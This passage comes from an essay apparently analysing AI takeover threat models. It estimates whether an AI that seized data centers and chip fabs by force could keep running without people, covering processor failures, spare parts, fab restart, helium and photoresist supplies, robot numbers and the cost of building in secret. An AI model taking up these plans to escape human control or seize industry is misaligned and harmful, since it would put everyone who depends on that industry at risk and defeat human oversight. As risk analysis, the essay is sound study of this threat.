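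Many of these failures wouldn't need a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which 23% of failures (across 19 large jobs at ByteDance) and 73% (on 256 GPUs) went away when operators restarted the work on the same machines. Applying both figures to 1 GW leaves roughly 50 to 150 failures a day that need a reset, a repair or a new part. If each would take a human four hours, 50 to 150 of the slow robots could keep up.

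Spare parts would be scarcer than workers. But if each failure ruins only one of a server's eight processors, robots could build working servers from the good parts of broken ones. Half of the processors would then still work after 9 to 23 years, unless they failed more often as they aged.

An AI that took over existing data centers would also have far more processors than it needed to survive. If it took over the 20 GW in Patel's US forecast for 2026, ran 1 GW at a time and stored the rest, the processors would last 100 to 140 years, or 50 to 70 years if half the stored equipment failed in storage. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years is therefore a deadline only for an AI that runs all its processors at once.

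### Restarting the chip factories

To grow, the AI would eventually need working fabs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that aren't in the textbooks, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

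Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AIs to do this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that future AIs might learn fast enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply applies to a handover or an investment boom, where AIs could work beside the staff for years before replacing them. After a sudden takeover by force, the AI might have to learn by trial and error alone, which would be slow because a complete wafer takes about three months to make. Lee's "decades" is a guess, but Samsung's Austin fab needed more than a month to recover from its power cut even with all its staff.

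In a long shutdown, fabs would also lose supplies that can't be stored for long, such as photoresist and liquid helium. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

In early 2026, during the war in the Middle East, Iranian strikes stopped helium production in Qatar, which had made a third of the world's supply. The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium in stock for several months and that recycling could cover only about 20% of demand. Stocks of bromine, which fabs use in etching, typically last up to six months.

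By July, the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). About 30% of the world's supply was still missing in November (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). Helium stocks gave chipmakers time to find other suppliers, but an AI without human suppliers would have to produce its own helium.

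The AI might not need many supplies for upkeep. With enough for four months of full production, the reference fab could make 80,000 logic wafers, enough to replace the worn-out processors in 1 GW of computing capacity for 7 to 10 years. A memory fab would have to do the same for memory chips. The AI could make all these wafers in one batch if it got both fabs working before the photoresist expired.

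### What would be left to pay for

The table shows how much of the $465 billion cost of a closed base would remain if the AI took over existing industry by force without damaging it. There might be nobody left to pay, so the dollar figures measure the labor and materials needed.

| Item | New closed base | Existing industry taken by force |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chip plants | $102 billion | $0 |
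| Power | $29 billion | $0–29 billion |
| Toolmaking plants | $32 billion | $0 |
| Learning the chip process and developing tools | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| One million robots and the plants that make them | $43 billion | $43 billion |
| Mines, refineries and all other plants | $176 billion | $0 |
| Stocks and spares | $43 billion | $8–11 billion |
| **Total** | **$465 billion** | **$91–123 billion** |

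Taking over existing industry would save 74% to 80% of the cost. The higher power figure applies if the AI has to build its own solar plants because it can't keep enough of the existing power plants running. Working machines and company records might reduce the cost of learning, but losing the staff could increase it.

The figure for robots is the most likely to be too low. A million robots might be enough to run a few plants of each kind, but existing industry is much larger and spread around the world. To replace 30 million people, the AI would need about 7 million robots that work at human speed without stopping, or 41 million of the slow ones. These would cost between $205 billion and $1.2 trillion, so the AI could spend more on robots than it saved by taking over existing factories.

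By late 2026 companies had probably made fewer than 150,000 humanoid robots in total. An AI that took over by force at that point would have to keep people working or leave most of the plants idle.

In a handover or an investment boom, the owners would buy the robots too, so the AI itself could pay almost nothing. But it would depend on people for longer, because the owners could still stop paying or shut down the plants.

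### When cost is an obstacle

Cost is a strong obstacle to an AI that has to build alone, since even an owned base costs $174 billion. Building in secret would cost more, because the AI would have to avoid large plants. By the 0.6 rule, ten plants, each a tenth of the usual size, cost 2.5 times as much as one full-size plant.

The cost of factories is a weak obstacle when the largest technology companies expect to profit from them, because those companies can afford to build them. An AI that could influence how the companies use their factories wouldn't have to raise the money itself.

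Investors would pay only for what seemed profitable, so they might never replace the last few workers at a remote mine. Cotra expects a period when robots do much of the physical work and AIs do most of the research, but nobody is sure whether AI could survive without the few people who remain.
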